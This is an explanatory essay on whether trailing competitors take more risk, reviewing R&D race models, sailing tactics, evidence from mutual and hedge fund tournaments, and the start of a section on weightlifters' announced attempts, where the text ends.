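The firms compete on a quality ladder, where every success produces the best product so far, so the follower can take the lead with a single success however far behind it is. It can use a standard method or a "crazy" one. The standard method is more likely to succeed for the same effort, but that effort costs more as the follower falls further behind, because it has to learn more of what the leader already knows. The cost of the crazy method does not depend on the gap. When the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method and keeps using it until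 it succeeds.

If the crazy method succeeds a fifth as often per unit of effort, for example, the follower switches to it only when standard effort costs more than five times as much as crazy effort. Both methods lead to the same prize, and the follower chooses the crazy one because the standard one has become too expensive. The laggards in the earlier models, by contrast, gamble because they want a wider spread of outcomes.

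Andrews illustrates this with the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who worked at an IBM laboratory in Zurich that others considered a backwater for the subject, would have needed years to catch up on those compounds. They instead tried a class of oxides called perovskites and far exceeded the previous record. The case fits the model, but Andrews chose it knowing the outcome. Researchers who tried unpromising materials and found nothing are much harder to count.

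The cost of the crazy method also affects how hard firms compete before either one uses it. In Andrews's simulations, making it cheaper increases the follower's effort when the gap is large. When the gap is small, it reduces both firms' effort, because the follower has less to fear from falling far behind and the leader has less to gain from pulling far ahead. A small cut in the method's cost may even reduce the time firms spend using it, because they stay close together for longer and a distant follower that works harder succeeds sooner.

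Together, these models suggest that a laggard will gamble when its gap to the leader is within a middle range. The lower limit is the gap at which ordinary competition stops being worthwhile, either because income from second place has fallen or because the standard method has become too expensive. In Liu's basic model this limit is zero, since a follower has no income and cannot win without overtaking. The upper limit is the gap at which the laggard quits. It exists only if competing is costly and the firm can quit, so a laggard with very cheap research or a generous sponsor might keep gambling however far behind it falls.

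Some laggards keep competing without gambling. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that the follower in earlier multistage models spends less than the leader and so tends to fall further behind, whereas real laggards often try to catch up. In one of his examples, the chip maker Transmeta unveiled an Intel-compatible chip with low power consumption in 2000. Intel promised to match it by the middle of the following year and announced further technologies that would put Intel ahead.

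In Doraszelski's model, a firm's past research continues to raise its chance of making the discovery. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can therefore ease off and still have a good chance of success, while a firm with a small stock has to rely on current research. Eventually, the follower works harder than the leader. The firms choose only how much research to do, not how risky it is, so a laggard that suddenly increases its budget may be trying to catch up without taking bigger risks.

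### Races with a deadline

In most of the models with no fixed end, a firm's best choice depends only on the gap. With a known deadline, it also depends on how much time is left. Markovich, Seccia and colleagues (2019) show this for a two-player contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The players' strategies for a given relative position change over time if they know when the contest will end, but stay the same if it could end at any moment. The paper was motivated by the war in Afghanistan, where Taliban attacks rose after the United States announced a date for starting to withdraw its troops, then declined as the date approached.

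The same gap becomes more serious for a laggard as the deadline approaches, because luck has less time to reverse it. Suppose the gap is as large as the standard deviation of the laggard's random movement over one year. If nothing else changes, the laggard has a 31% chance of being ahead at the deadline if four years remain, a 16% chance if one year remains and a 2% chance if three months remain.

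A laggard can also accept worse gambles as the deadline approaches. When the gap was 10 points and a risky method raised the spread of the final difference from 7.1 to 20.6, the laggard could lose up to 19 points of average performance before the safe method became the better choice. That limit covers all the remaining time, and it depends on the ratio of the two spreads, which is the same whether the methods run for one year or four. A laggard that must commit to one method until the deadline should therefore accept a loss of at most about 5 points a year if four years remain, but up to 19 points if only one year remains.

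Papers that cite *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* have extended the theory of variance choice to weightlifters, families of mutual funds, environmental R&D and startups that hope to be bought. *Distributional Competition* (2026) is more general and lets players choose, at a cost, the whole distribution of their results. A firm's mix of projects, for instance, gives it a distribution of possible discovery times.

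*To Fight or to Give Up?* (Ryvkin, 2022) models two players who see each other's positions in real time and compete until a fixed deadline. Their performance depends on both effort and luck. Both work hard while they are tied, but effort drops sharply once one of them takes the lead. A larger prize or greater ability therefore does not necessarily increase total effort. Ryvkin suggests dividing a contest into parts, or giving one player a head start when the two are unequal.

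In Ryvkin's contest, players choose only how hard to work and cannot change how much luck matters. No firm formally leaves, but a laggard that has almost stopped working has effectively quit. In Liu's model, the follower can stay in the race because it can turn to a risky method. Without that option, it would quit as soon as it fell behind.

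## Why might a laggard choose a less promising research method?

The follower in Liu's model stays in the race by making its results more variable. A follower can also improve its chances with a method no riskier than the leader's, as long as the two methods do not succeed and fail together.

The two-player formula for the spread of the final difference assumed that the players' luck was unrelated. Without that assumption it becomes

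s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores: 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose again that the gap is 10 points and both standard deviations are 5. If the correlation is 0.5, s is 5 and the laggard wins 2.3% of the time. If the laggard finds a method whose luck has nothing to do with the leader's, s rises to 7.1 and it wins 7.9% of the time. It would give up about 4 points of average performance to make that change, although its own standard deviation stays at 5.

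### Two firms and two methods

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this choice in a race with no fixed end. In each period, two firms each spend a fixed research budget on method a or method b, without seeing the other's choice. Method a succeeds with probability α and method b with probability β, and a success moves a firm one step up a quality ladder. The firms succeed or fail together if they use the same method, and independently if they use different ones. Each firm's income depends only on the gap between their positions on the ladder, and the two incomes always add up to the same total.

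Cabral's example is a pair of laboratories looking for a better superconductor. Whether a particular ceramic works depends on the ceramic, not on who tests it, so two laboratories that test the same one get the same answer. The assumption that firms sharing a method get the same outcome fits less well where skill matters, but the result requires only that their outcomes be more correlated when they share a method than when they don't, and that this correlation be equally high whichever method they share.

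If the laggard copies the leader's method, both advance or neither does, so the gap stays the same. If the leader uses method a and the laggard uses method b, the gap narrows by one step when only b succeeds, which has probability (1 − α)β, and widens when only a succeeds, which has probability α(1 − β). The table shows the results when a succeeds half the time and b succeeds 40% of the time.

| Leader's method | Laggard's method | Gap closes | Gap widens | No change |
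|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| b | b | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| a | b | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| b | a | 30% | 20% | 50% |

When the leader uses method a, the laggard can catch up only by using the worse method, which carries a 30% chance of falling another step behind. As in Cabral and Anderson's model, a distant laggard accepts this risk because it has more to gain than to lose, while the leader would rather keep the gap as it is.

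The laggard's own results vary slightly less with method b than with the better method, a. The variance of a single attempt is 0.24 for b and 0.25 for a, so choosing b is not a gamble in the usual sense. A study that measured only the spread of each firm's results would therefore miss this kind of risk-taking.

### Matching pennies

The leader wants to use the same method as the laggard, while the laggard wants to use a different one. When the two methods are equally good, this is the game of matching pennies, in which each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A predictable player loses, so each firm chooses between the methods at random with equal probability. The firms therefore use different methods in half the periods. If each method succeeds half the time, the gap closes with probability 12.5% per period and widens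 with the same probability.

Cabral proves that even when a is slightly better than b, the laggard uses a less than half the time. If the laggard split its time evenly, the leader would always choose a, because a would match the laggard's choice as often as b would and succeed more often. The laggard would then do better to use b all the time, but that would make the leader want to switch to b too. The firms' choices are stable only when the laggard uses b so often that the leader has no reason to prefer either method.

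How often that is depends on R, the leader's loss from a step back divided by its gain from a step forward. Solving Cabral's equations gives

laggard's share of time on a = (BR − A) / ((A + B)(R − 1))

where A is the 30% chance in the table and B is the 20% chance. The leader's share is one minus the laggard's. For a leader that already earns the maximum, R is 2 if firms discount income by 4% per period. The laggard then uses a only 20% of the time and the leader uses it 80% of the time.

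With these shares, the gap closes in 14% of periods and widens in 20%, so on average it grows by one step about every 17 periods. It would not have grown if both firms had always used method a. The laggard accepts a worse average position in return for some chance of catching up.

Economists call a leader's tendency to pull further ahead increasing dominance. Earlier explanations relied on what Cabral calls the efficiency effect, in which the leader works harder than the laggard because the two firms together earn more when they are far apart. Cabral rules this out by fixing the firms' research budgets and their combined income. In this model, a lead can grow even though the leader spends no more on research than its rival.

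### When the laggard should copy

The argument holds only if the two methods are close in promise. If the leader uses method a, the laggard gains from using method b only if a step forward helps it more than A/B times as much as a step back hurts it, where A and B are the odds of success for a and b (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If a succeeds 50% of the time, that ratio is 1.5 when b succeeds 40% of the time, 4 when b succeeds 20% of the time, and 9 when b succeeds 10% of the time. Cabral says that both firms use a once it is sufficiently better.

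That limit seems to hold only while the laggard has income to lose. In Cabral's set-up, a firm that is far enough behind earns nothing, and would continue to earn nothing if both firms used method a permanently. If method b succeeds 10% of the time, it offers a 5% chance of closing the gap by one step, which would be better. So an extremely unpromising method can still attract a laggard that earns nothing, while one with a decent income should copy the leader.

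Cabral's main result also covers only large gaps. It extends to every gap if firms are very patient and the leader always earns more than the laggard. If firms are impatient, a small gap can shrink on average.

Secrecy also affects how fast the lead grows. In the numerical example, a leader that can see the laggard's choice before making its own always copies it, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard can see the leader's choice instead, it always picks the other method. The leader then uses a, the laggard uses b, and the gap grows by 0.1 steps per period, compared with 0.06 when both choices are secret. The laggard is still better off than under secrecy, because its chance of closing the gap rises from 14% to 20%. These results are the opposite of Cabral's conjecture that the lead would grow faster if the leader could see the laggard's choice and more slowly if the laggard could see the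 leader's.

### Covering a rival at sea

Cabral compares the model to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader's best strategy is to "cover" the other boat, which means sailing where it sails. Imperial College London describes research by Jan-Michael Ross and Dmitry Sharapov on this tactic, based on head-to-head races in the 2011–12 America's Cup World Series. If the leader copies the trailing boat, a change of wind helps or hurts both equally. The leader doesn't need to work out whether the other crew's move was wise. Unlike the firms in Cabral's model, the leading boat can usually see its rival's move before responding.

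Covering fails if the leader is much slower than its rival, as the deciding race of the 1983 America's Cup illustrates. According to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *race of the century* (2013), the American yacht *Liberty* led *Australia II* by almost a minute at the start of a downwind leg. *Australia II* was sailing faster and stayed in the better breeze. *Liberty* turned to cover it, ran into lighter wind and lost the lead.

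*Australia II* then covered *Liberty* on the final leg, through more than 40 changes of direction. Near the finish, the American skipper, Dennis Conner, sailed wide of the shortest course, hoping for a helpful wind shift. He was behind, and he chose a worse route because a better one gave him no way to pass. *Australia II* stayed close and won by 41 seconds.

In a sailing race, a leader cannot cover several boats that sail in different directions. Cabral says the best strategy is then much more complicated, and suspects the same is true of research races. If two laggards work on different methods, a leader with one project can match only one of them. Matching is also harder when there are more methods to choose from. When Cabral allows many equally good methods, each firm picks one at random, so with ten methods the leader matches even a single rival only one time in ten.

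Copying may still help a leader with many rivals. Sharapov and Ross (2023), in *Whom should a leader imitate?*, used a computer model and an empirical test to compare two simple rules for choosing which rival to copy. Copying the most similar rival protected the lead better when conditions changed rarely and slightly, but copying the second-placed rival worked better when changes were larger and more frequent.

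### Who tries the unusual method?

In Andrews's model, the laggard also tries the unusual or "crazy" method, but only because the standard one has become too expensive. The firms' successes are independent even when they use the same method, so a firm gains nothing just by choosing a different method from its rival. In one simulation, the follower switches when it is two steps behind. It then works harder but succeeds less often than it would have with the standard method.

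The two explanations differ on how the leader behaves. In Andrews's account, the leader always uses the standard method, while in Cabral's it sometimes uses the worse one (20% of the time in the example) to guard against its rival choosing it. If the leader switched permanently to the unusual method, Cabral's laggard would switch to the standard one, but Andrews's would have no reason to switch unless the costs changed. The discovery of perovskite superconductors fits both accounts, because Bednorz and Müller were outsiders to the conventional approach and also avoided duplicating it.

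Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion. In their patent race, two firms choose between a traditional method with a known success rate and an innovative method that might not work. The innovative method works either for both firms or for neither. If it works, it is faster than the traditional method, though one firm may be better at using it. Each firm sees what the other is trying, so both become more pessimistic about the innovative method the longer it is tried without a breakthrough.

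Equally able firms give up the innovative method at the same time. When their abilities differ, the stronger firm uses the innovative method until that method no longer gives it a better chance of immediate success than the traditional one. The weaker firm always stops earlier, at a point that depends on how the firms share the prize.

Suppose the traditional method takes ten years on average. The innovative method, if it works, takes the stronger firm two and a half years and the weaker firm five. Both firms start out 80% sure that it works and discount the future at 5% a year. The stronger firm then gives up on the innovative method when its confidence falls to 25%, while the weaker firm's own break-even point is 50%. The table, calculated from Das and Klein's equations, shows what happens if no breakthrough comes.

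| Winner's share of the prize | Confidence at which the weaker firm gives up | Years until it does | Years the stronger firm then continues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 50% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 42% | 2.9 | 1.9 |

When the firms share the prize equally, the weaker firm steps aside early because it benefits just as much from its rival's success. When the winner takes all, the weaker firm continues past its own break-even point. Its failures discourage the stronger firm, which then spends less time on the method where it has the greater advantage. Both stepping aside too early and persisting too long delay the expected breakthrough. In the example, a winner's share of 60% brings the breakthrough soonest. In the 2024 journal version, Das and Klein describe the result as too much clustering in the innovative method, compared with what two cooperating firms would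 choose.

Strong patents therefore push the weaker firm towards the same method as its rival, whereas Cabral's laggard tries to avoid its rival's method. One reason for the difference is that neither firm in Das and Klein's race starts ahead. The weaker firm is less productive, but it has no gap to close, because a single success wins the race for either firm. Das and Klein's model applies to a laggard only if being behind also means being worse at research.

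Much then depends on whether the leader's strengths carry over to the new method. Bednorz and Müller's lack of expertise in organic compounds did not hold them back with perovskites. In Das and Klein's race, by contrast, the stronger firm might have a larger or better research department, which helps it most with the innovative method. An untested way of training AI models could help or hurt the leader, depending on whether it needs even more of the leader's expertise and computing power or replaces them. Das and Klein's example is the search for an Alzheimer's drug, in which one company's failed trial also informs its competitors. Pfizer left that search in January 2018 while others continued, and Das and Klein take this as a sign that firms in real research races differ in ability.

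## Do trailing fund managers take more risk?

Economists have tested the theory extensively on mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in shares or bonds. Thousands of these funds compete every year, and researchers can use their published returns to measure how each fund ranks and how much its returns vary.

### Why funds resemble a tournament

Most mutual funds charge a fixed percentage of the money they manage, so they earn more when investors put in more. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a strategy+business article by Keith Brown and Laura Starks, puts the typical fee at about 0.25% to 0.60% of assets. According to the article, investors choose funds mainly by past returns, so successful funds attract most of the new money while unsuccessful ones stay about the same size.

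Chen, Hughson and Stoughton measured this pattern in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*. They ranked US equity funds of each investment style by annual return and divided them into twenty groups. New money increased the size of the top group by nearly 12% over the following year, and inflows rose most steeply with rank among the top fifth of funds. For a fund that manages $1 billion and charges 0.5%, an inflow of 12% would add $600,000 to yearly fees of $5 million.

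Economists call the link between a fund's returns and the new money it attracts the flow–performance relation. It is convex, so moving up a few places in the rankings brings in much more money near the top than near the bottom. A fund can therefore gain more from good luck than it loses from equally bad luck.

The manager who picks the investments also benefits. In an example from Brown and Starks, a manager earns a bonus of a full year's salary for finishing in the top quarter of comparable funds, half a year's salary for finishing in the rest of the top half, and nothing for finishing below the median. *Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers* (Cen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses US Census Bureau data to show that managers' pay depends mainly on how much money they manage.

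Still, competition among funds is not winner-take-all. Many funds attract new money each year, and a trailing fund continues to earn fees on the money it already has. Its manager could also lose their job if a risky bet fails.

### The 1996 test

Brown and colleagues studied 334 growth-oriented funds, using data from 1976 to 1991. They treated each calendar year as a tournament and calculated each fund's return up to the middle of the year. They also divided the standard deviation of the fund's returns after that point by the standard deviation before it.

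They then sorted the funds into four groups, according to whether each figure was above or below the median. If a fund's rank had no connection with its later risk, each group would hold about a quarter of the funds. Instead, more than a quarter were laggards with large increases in risk. Brown and Starks report that the pattern held for 1980–1991 as a whole but was much stronger in the last few years. They connect this trend with the media's growing attention to fund rankings.

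The test compares laggards only with leaders. Suppose the leaders cut their volatility from 15% to 13% while the laggards stay at 15%. The ratio of new to old volatility is then 0.87 for the leaders and 1 for the laggards, so the laggards are classed as high-risk even though their volatility hasn't changed.

Returns also measure how much a fund's value moved, which is not quite the same as what its manager decided. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, examined the decisions more directly. They first estimated the flow–performance relation for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. They then used its shape to work out which funds could expect to attract more money by raising their risk and which by lowering it.

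Chevalier and Ellison then compared the shares that funds held in September and December of the same year, and found that funds had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in line with these incentives. This is good evidence that funds respond to them. But it does not mean that every trailing fund takes more risk, because the incentive to gamble depends on how the curve bends at a fund's current position.

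### Apparent gambling without gamblers

If returns follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from six monthly returns typically misses the true figure by about 30%, compared with about 6% for one calculated from half a year of daily returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns and found that the laggards' relative increase in risk disappeared.

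Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to predict the next. When gains tend to follow gains and losses follow losses, daily movements build on one another and monthly returns vary more. An autocorrelation of 0.1, for example, raises monthly volatility by about 10% even if daily volatility stays the same. If autocorrelation changes differently for leaders and laggards, monthly data can therefore show a change in risk even when managers did not choose to make one.

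In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Schwarz (2012) identified another problem, sorting bias. Researchers who sort funds by their returns in the first half of the year also tend to sort them by risk. Unusually high or low volatility then tends to return to normal (mean reversion).

Suppose two funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but one happens to reach 18% in the first half of the year and the other only 12%. If the market rises, the riskier fund will probably be ahead at midyear. When both return to 15%, the leader appears to have cut its risk and the laggard to have raised it. If the market falls, the riskier fund will probably be behind, so when both return to 15%, the laggard appears to have cut its risk.

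This bias helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. After correcting for it, Schwarz found that laggards raised their risk in the second half of the year, whatever the market had done in the first half. *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) argues that the bias systematically affects only tests that sort funds into boxes. A regression can remove much of it by comparing funds that had similar volatility in the first half of the year.

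Even in a test free of sorting bias, changes in the market can look like decisions by managers. In *Fund performance and subsequent risk* (2015), Karoui and Meier point out that shares tend to become more volatile after they fall. One reason is that a lower share price makes a company's debts larger relative to the value of its shares, so the same news moves the price more. A trailing fund that holds such shares can become riskier even if its manager makes no trades.

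To separate the two causes, Karoui and Meier examined the holdings of 5,565 actively managed US equity funds from 1991 to 2010. They calculated how much each fund's volatility would have changed if the manager had kept the same portfolio, and attributed the rest of the change to trading. The changes that would have happened without trading accounted for about 66% of the variation in funds' risk changes. The effect of trading in the second half of the year was not reliably related to a fund's midyear rank.

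They did find that trades in the first half of the year made laggards slightly riskier later. Volatility differed by about half a percentage point between the very bottom and the very top of the ranking, which they consider small.

Karoui and Meier also ran the usual test on 570 index funds, which copy a list of shares and do not try to beat one another. Over the whole period, index funds that were behind at midyear also became riskier relative to those that were ahead, as did individual shares that had performed badly. Since the test gives this result even for funds that are not competing, it cannot show that the managers of other funds are gambling.

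### Models in which leaders take more risk

Busse's results, if anything, suggested that leaders raised their risk more than laggards. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) shows that a tournament can produce this pattern, so the pattern does not rule out a tournament.

The model has a very large number of risk-neutral managers, who can hold shares or a safe bond but cannot borrow or bet on falling prices. Investors reward managers according to how far they finish above the industry average. The reward is convex, so every manager wants to finish as far from the average as possible, even at the risk of finishing below it.

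Suppose that all funds started the year with $100, the average fund still has $100, and half of the industry's money is in shares. If shares rise by 10%, the average fund gains $5. A leader with $110 would gain $11 if it held only shares, $6 more than the average, and nothing if it held only bonds, $5 less than the average. A laggard with $90 would gain $9 in shares, $4 more than the average, and nothing in bonds, again $5 less. If shares fall by 10%, these gaps are the same size but in the opposite direction. The leader therefore moves furthest from the average by holding shares and the laggard by holding bonds, so the leader takes more risk.

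In this model, sufficiently risk-averse managers hardly respond to their midyear position because they care little about winning. When Basak and Makarov remove the model's limits on borrowing and short selling, the main result still holds for managers who care strongly about attracting new money, but not always for more cautious ones.

Taylor's 2003 model, which Basak and Makarov also discuss, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Two managers choose between a risky and a safe asset. As in Cabral's model of two laboratories, they are playing matching pennies. The leader wants to make the same choice as the trailing manager, who wants to choose differently, so both choose at random.

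Suppose that shares rise more often than they fall, so a laggard holding shares overtakes a leader holding the safe asset 30% of the time, while a laggard holding the safe asset overtakes a leader holding shares 20% of the time. In equilibrium, the leader holds shares 60% of the time and the laggard 40%. If the laggard held shares more often, the leader could copy it by holding shares too.

These models make it difficult to test whether funds behave as if they are in a tournament, since either pattern of risk-taking could fit. They matter less for the narrower question of whether laggards gamble, because trailing managers who take less risk than leading ones are not gambling to catch up, even if they care a great deal about their rank.

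### Fear of dismissal

A trailing manager may also avoid risk to keep their job. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, argue that pay encourages trailing managers to take more risk, while the threat of dismissal encourages them to take less. Which motive is stronger depends on the state of the market.

Kempf and colleagues expected trailing managers to raise their risk relative to leaders when share prices rise and to cut it when prices fall. When prices rise, investors put a lot of new money into funds, so reaching the top is worth more. Few funds close and many new ones open, so a dismissed manager can probably find another job. When prices fall, there is less new money to win, more funds close and other jobs are scarcer.

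They tested this on 18,924 yearly observations of US equity funds from 1980 to 2003 and found both patterns. The difference between laggards and leaders was larger when the market rose or fell more strongly. They measured risk from the shares that funds held, so that an unexpected change in the volatility of those shares would not be mistaken for a manager's decision.

Sorting bias could produce a similar pattern, because risky funds tend to lead in rising markets and trail in falling ones. Using holdings data reduces this problem, but a manager whose portfolio has become riskier than planned may sell some of its riskier shares for reasons unrelated to rank. Kempf and colleagues report that their main results hold when they allow for such corrections. Whether the pattern depends on the market remains disputed, because Schwarz found that trailing funds raised their risk after both good and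 bad first halves of the year.

The threat of dismissal deters managers from taking large risks only if playing safe would probably save their jobs. A manager who expects to be fired anyway may take a large risk, hoping that a good result will save their job. Kempf and colleagues think only managers who ignore the longer term are strongly tempted to do this, because a catastrophic result could end any chance of another job in the industry.

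The size of the prize seems to matter too. According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, before 2000 trailing managers took more risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not, and risk-taking declined as the flow–performance relation became less convex. The same study found that laggards raised their risk by less when funds were doing well on average, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they gamble most in rising markets. Results also differ between types of fund. *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, by Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, found no tournament behaviour among global and international funds.

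### Leaders who lock in

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's model predicts that a leader with a large enough lead will cut its risk, while laggards keep taking as much risk as they can. They tested this on 58,419 yearly observations of US equity funds from 1999 to 2022. Each of 12 investment styles counted as one tournament per year, which gave 288 tournaments. Leaders were the top fifth of each style by return at the end of June, and laggards were the bottom fifth.

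Chen and colleagues used daily returns to compare each fund's annualized volatility in the two halves of the year. Volatility in the middle group typically fell by 1.98 percentage points in the second half. It fell by 0.421 points more than that among leaders and 0.337 points more among laggards. So laggards' risk rose slightly relative to leaders', as in the 1996 study, but not relative to the middle group's.

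These results suggest that the 1996 finding could have come from leaders protecting their position while laggards did nothing unusual, since the four-box test would have produced the same result. But the results do not show that this happened before 1992. The sample begins in 1999, about when trailing managers seem to have stopped raising their risk, so Brown and colleagues may have been right about the laggards they studied.

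The best evidence that leaders lock in their gains is that those with bigger leads cut volatility more, by an extra 0.63 points for each additional percentage point of lead. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 10-point lead and a 6.3-point cut, but leads that large are rare. Half of the leaders were less than 1.53 points above the cut-off for the top fifth, and only one in twenty was more than 3.35 points above it.

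The table shows, in percentage points, how much more leaders changed their volatility than the middle group did. The December figures compare funds' volatility in December with their volatility in the first half of the year, with funds ranked by their returns up to the end of November.

| Position among funds of the same style | July to December | December only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20%, but outside the top 10% | +0.10 | −0.11 |
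| Top 10%, but outside the top 5% | +0.01 | −1.14 |
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.27 |

At midyear, the average cut in risk among leading funds came entirely from those in the top 5%. By December, funds just below them were also cutting risk. This fits the theory, because a lead of a given size is safer when less time is left to lose it.

Laggards also cut their risk more the further behind they were, although the relationship was weaker than for leaders. This contradicts the model's prediction that laggards would keep taking maximum risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that they may have cut risk because they feared being fired. Later in the year, the laggards' extra cut became too small to distinguish from zero.

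Mean reversion could explain part of these results. A fund with an unusually volatile first half is likely to finish that half near the top or the bottom. When its volatility returns to normal, it will appear to have cut its risk, especially if its return was extreme. Chen and colleagues answer that mean reversion does not explain why the size of a lead matters more than the size of a deficit. That is a reasonable defence of the difference between leaders and laggards, but mean reversion could still be a cause of the cuts that both groups made.

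### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow and bet on falling prices much more freely than mutual funds. Their managers usually receive a share of the profits. Most funds also have a high-water mark, so the manager must recover earlier losses before receiving that share again. A manager far below the mark is unlikely to receive a share of the profits without a large gain.

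In *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, Andrews and Gadgil (2024) studied 10,274 yearly observations of hedge funds from 2013 to 2022. As economists at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, they could use confidential reports that large funds must file with the country's financial regulator. These reports avoid a weakness of commercial databases, where funds can choose not to report bad results.

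Funds in the bottom fifth at midyear raised the standard deviation of their monthly returns in the second half of the year by 0.4 percentage points more than the middle three-fifths did, and funds in the top fifth raised it by 0.2 points more. The average standard deviation for all funds was 4%. Funds below their high-water mark raised their standard deviation by 0.1 points more than funds above theirs.

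Mutual funds at the top and bottom of the ranking, by contrast, both cut their risk relative to those in the middle. The rules and incentives differ, and so do the statistical methods. Andrews and Gadgil control for volatility in the first half of the year, which Chen and colleagues' main regressions do not. They estimate that a fund one point more volatile than its peers in the first half loses about half a point of volatility in the second.

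Their control may create a bias in the other direction, because it estimates volatility from only six monthly returns. If two funds have the same measured volatility, the one with the more extreme half-year return is probably riskier than those six returns suggest. Its measured volatility may rise in the second half of the year even if its manager changes nothing, so both the best and the worst funds would appear to have raised their risk.

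Both kinds of bias affect leaders and laggards in the same direction, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than the change in either one. Andrews and Gadgil conclude that laggards drive the overall relationship between rank and risk. They also say that no single year explains their results, but their yearly estimates show that 2022 was very unusual, with the bottom fifth raising its monthly volatility by 1.5 points and the top fifth cutting it by 0.5 points.

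Excluding 2022, the average of their estimates for the other nine years, weighted by the number of funds, shows almost no difference between laggards and leaders. Risk rose by about 0.24 points for the bottom fifth and 0.20 points for the top fifth. In 2020, the top fifth raised its risk by about 0.4 points more than the bottom fifth.

Lagging hedge funds also raised their risk more when their investors could leave easily. A fund in the bottom fifth raised its monthly volatility by 0.2 points more if investors could withdraw all their money within 30 days than if they could withdraw none. The increase in risk was also larger when a few large investors owned most of the fund. The threat of withdrawals seems to have encouraged hedge fund managers to gamble, whereas the threat of dismissal seemed to discourage mutual fund managers from doing so. This difference makes sense if the hedge fund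 managers expected to lose clients unless they recovered, while the mutual fund managers expected to keep their jobs unless they did even worse.

Funds that borrowed changed their risk less in response to poor performance, perhaps because lenders monitor them and can demand more collateral. The difference in risk-taking between the bottom and the top of the ranking was about 0.5 points among funds that did not borrow and 0.1 points among funds that did. But volatility in the bottom fifth rose by almost the same amount whether or not the funds borrowed, so it is unclear how much lenders restrain the worst performers.

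Changes in market exposure give some direct evidence of what trailing managers did. Funds in the bottom fifth increased their total exposure, relative to their investors' capital, by about 10 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. This is small compared with the average exposure of 500%, and part of it may have happened automatically, because losses reduce the capital behind any positions a fund keeps. When Andrews and Gadgil left out derivatives and other off-balance-sheet exposures, they instead estimated a decrease, which they could not distinguish from zero.

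In the second half of the year, the top hedge funds' returns moved less closely with the industry's, while the laggards' returns became more sensitive to the industry's. This suggests that the laggards were scaling up common bets more than looking for unusual ones. Cabral's model suggests that a laggard should instead choose different investments from its rivals.

### How much difference the gambles make

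The table compares the average effects in the two largest recent studies.

| | Mutual funds (Chen and colleagues) | Hedge funds (Andrews and Gadgil) |
|---|---|---|
| Average volatility | 20% a year | 4% a month |
| Laggards' change relative to the middle group | −0.34 points | +0.4 points |
| Leaders' change relative to the middle group | −0.42 points | +0.2 points |
| Laggards' change minus leaders' change | +0.08 points | +0.2 points |
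| The same difference as a share of average volatility | 0.4% | 5% |

Theory would predict the larger effect among hedge funds, because their managers have more freedom to change their risk, although this effect depends heavily on 2022. Both effects are small compared with the gambles in the theoretical examples, where a laggard might quadruple its standard deviation.

Suppose two funds have equal volatility and the laggard has a 15.9% chance of overtaking the leader. If the laggard raises its volatility by 5%, its chance increases only to 16.5%. Raising its volatility by 0.4% would make almost no difference.

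Larger gambles do not seem to help laggards much on average. Swedroe's *Underperformance Can Mean More Risk* describes research by Li, Tiwari and Tong on mutual funds whose holdings move further from their benchmark index after poor results. Funds within "striking distance" of the winners increased their risk most, which fits the idea that laggards gamble when they are moderately far behind. The added risk made a fund more likely to rise in the ranking, but a small chance of a severe loss cancelled out the benefit to its average final position.

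The evidence that trailing mutual fund managers take more risk is therefore weak for recent decades. It is somewhat stronger for the years before 2000, when they had more new money to win, though Busse's daily data cast doubt on the original result. Managers with large leads probably reduce their risk, but researchers need to compare funds' trades to rule out that their investments just became less volatile.

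A small average increase in risk can also reflect large gambles by a few funds. If one trailing hedge fund in ten doubled its monthly volatility from 4% to 8% and the other nine changed nothing, the average increase would be 0.4 points, the same as Andrews and Gadgil found for the bottom fifth.

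## Do trailing contestants gamble in sport and in the laboratory?

Researchers who study funds must infer a manager's choices from returns, which luck and the market also affect. Sport and laboratory contests allow cleaner tests because everyone can see who is ahead, the prizes are known, and an observer can often record a contestant's choice before luck affects the result.

With such data, researchers can distinguish three claims that people often merge: that laggards take more risk than leaders, that they take the amount of risk that gives them the best chance of winning, and that the extra risk helps them. One claim can be true while another is false, since a laggard might gamble more than the leader but still too little, or gamble when it would have done better to play safe.

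### What weightlifters announce

The best evidence that trailing competitors take more risk than leaders comes from Genakos and Pagliero's study of weightlifting. A lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the final score is the sum of the heaviest weights successfully lifted in each. Before every attempt the lifter publicly announces the weight, and a board displays the results so far. The study covers 3,763 athletes and 41,550 attempts at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

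Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because success is worth more but failure is more likely. On average, each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by 1.2 percentage points. Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's announcements at different ranks within the same competition so that differences in ability would not distort the result.

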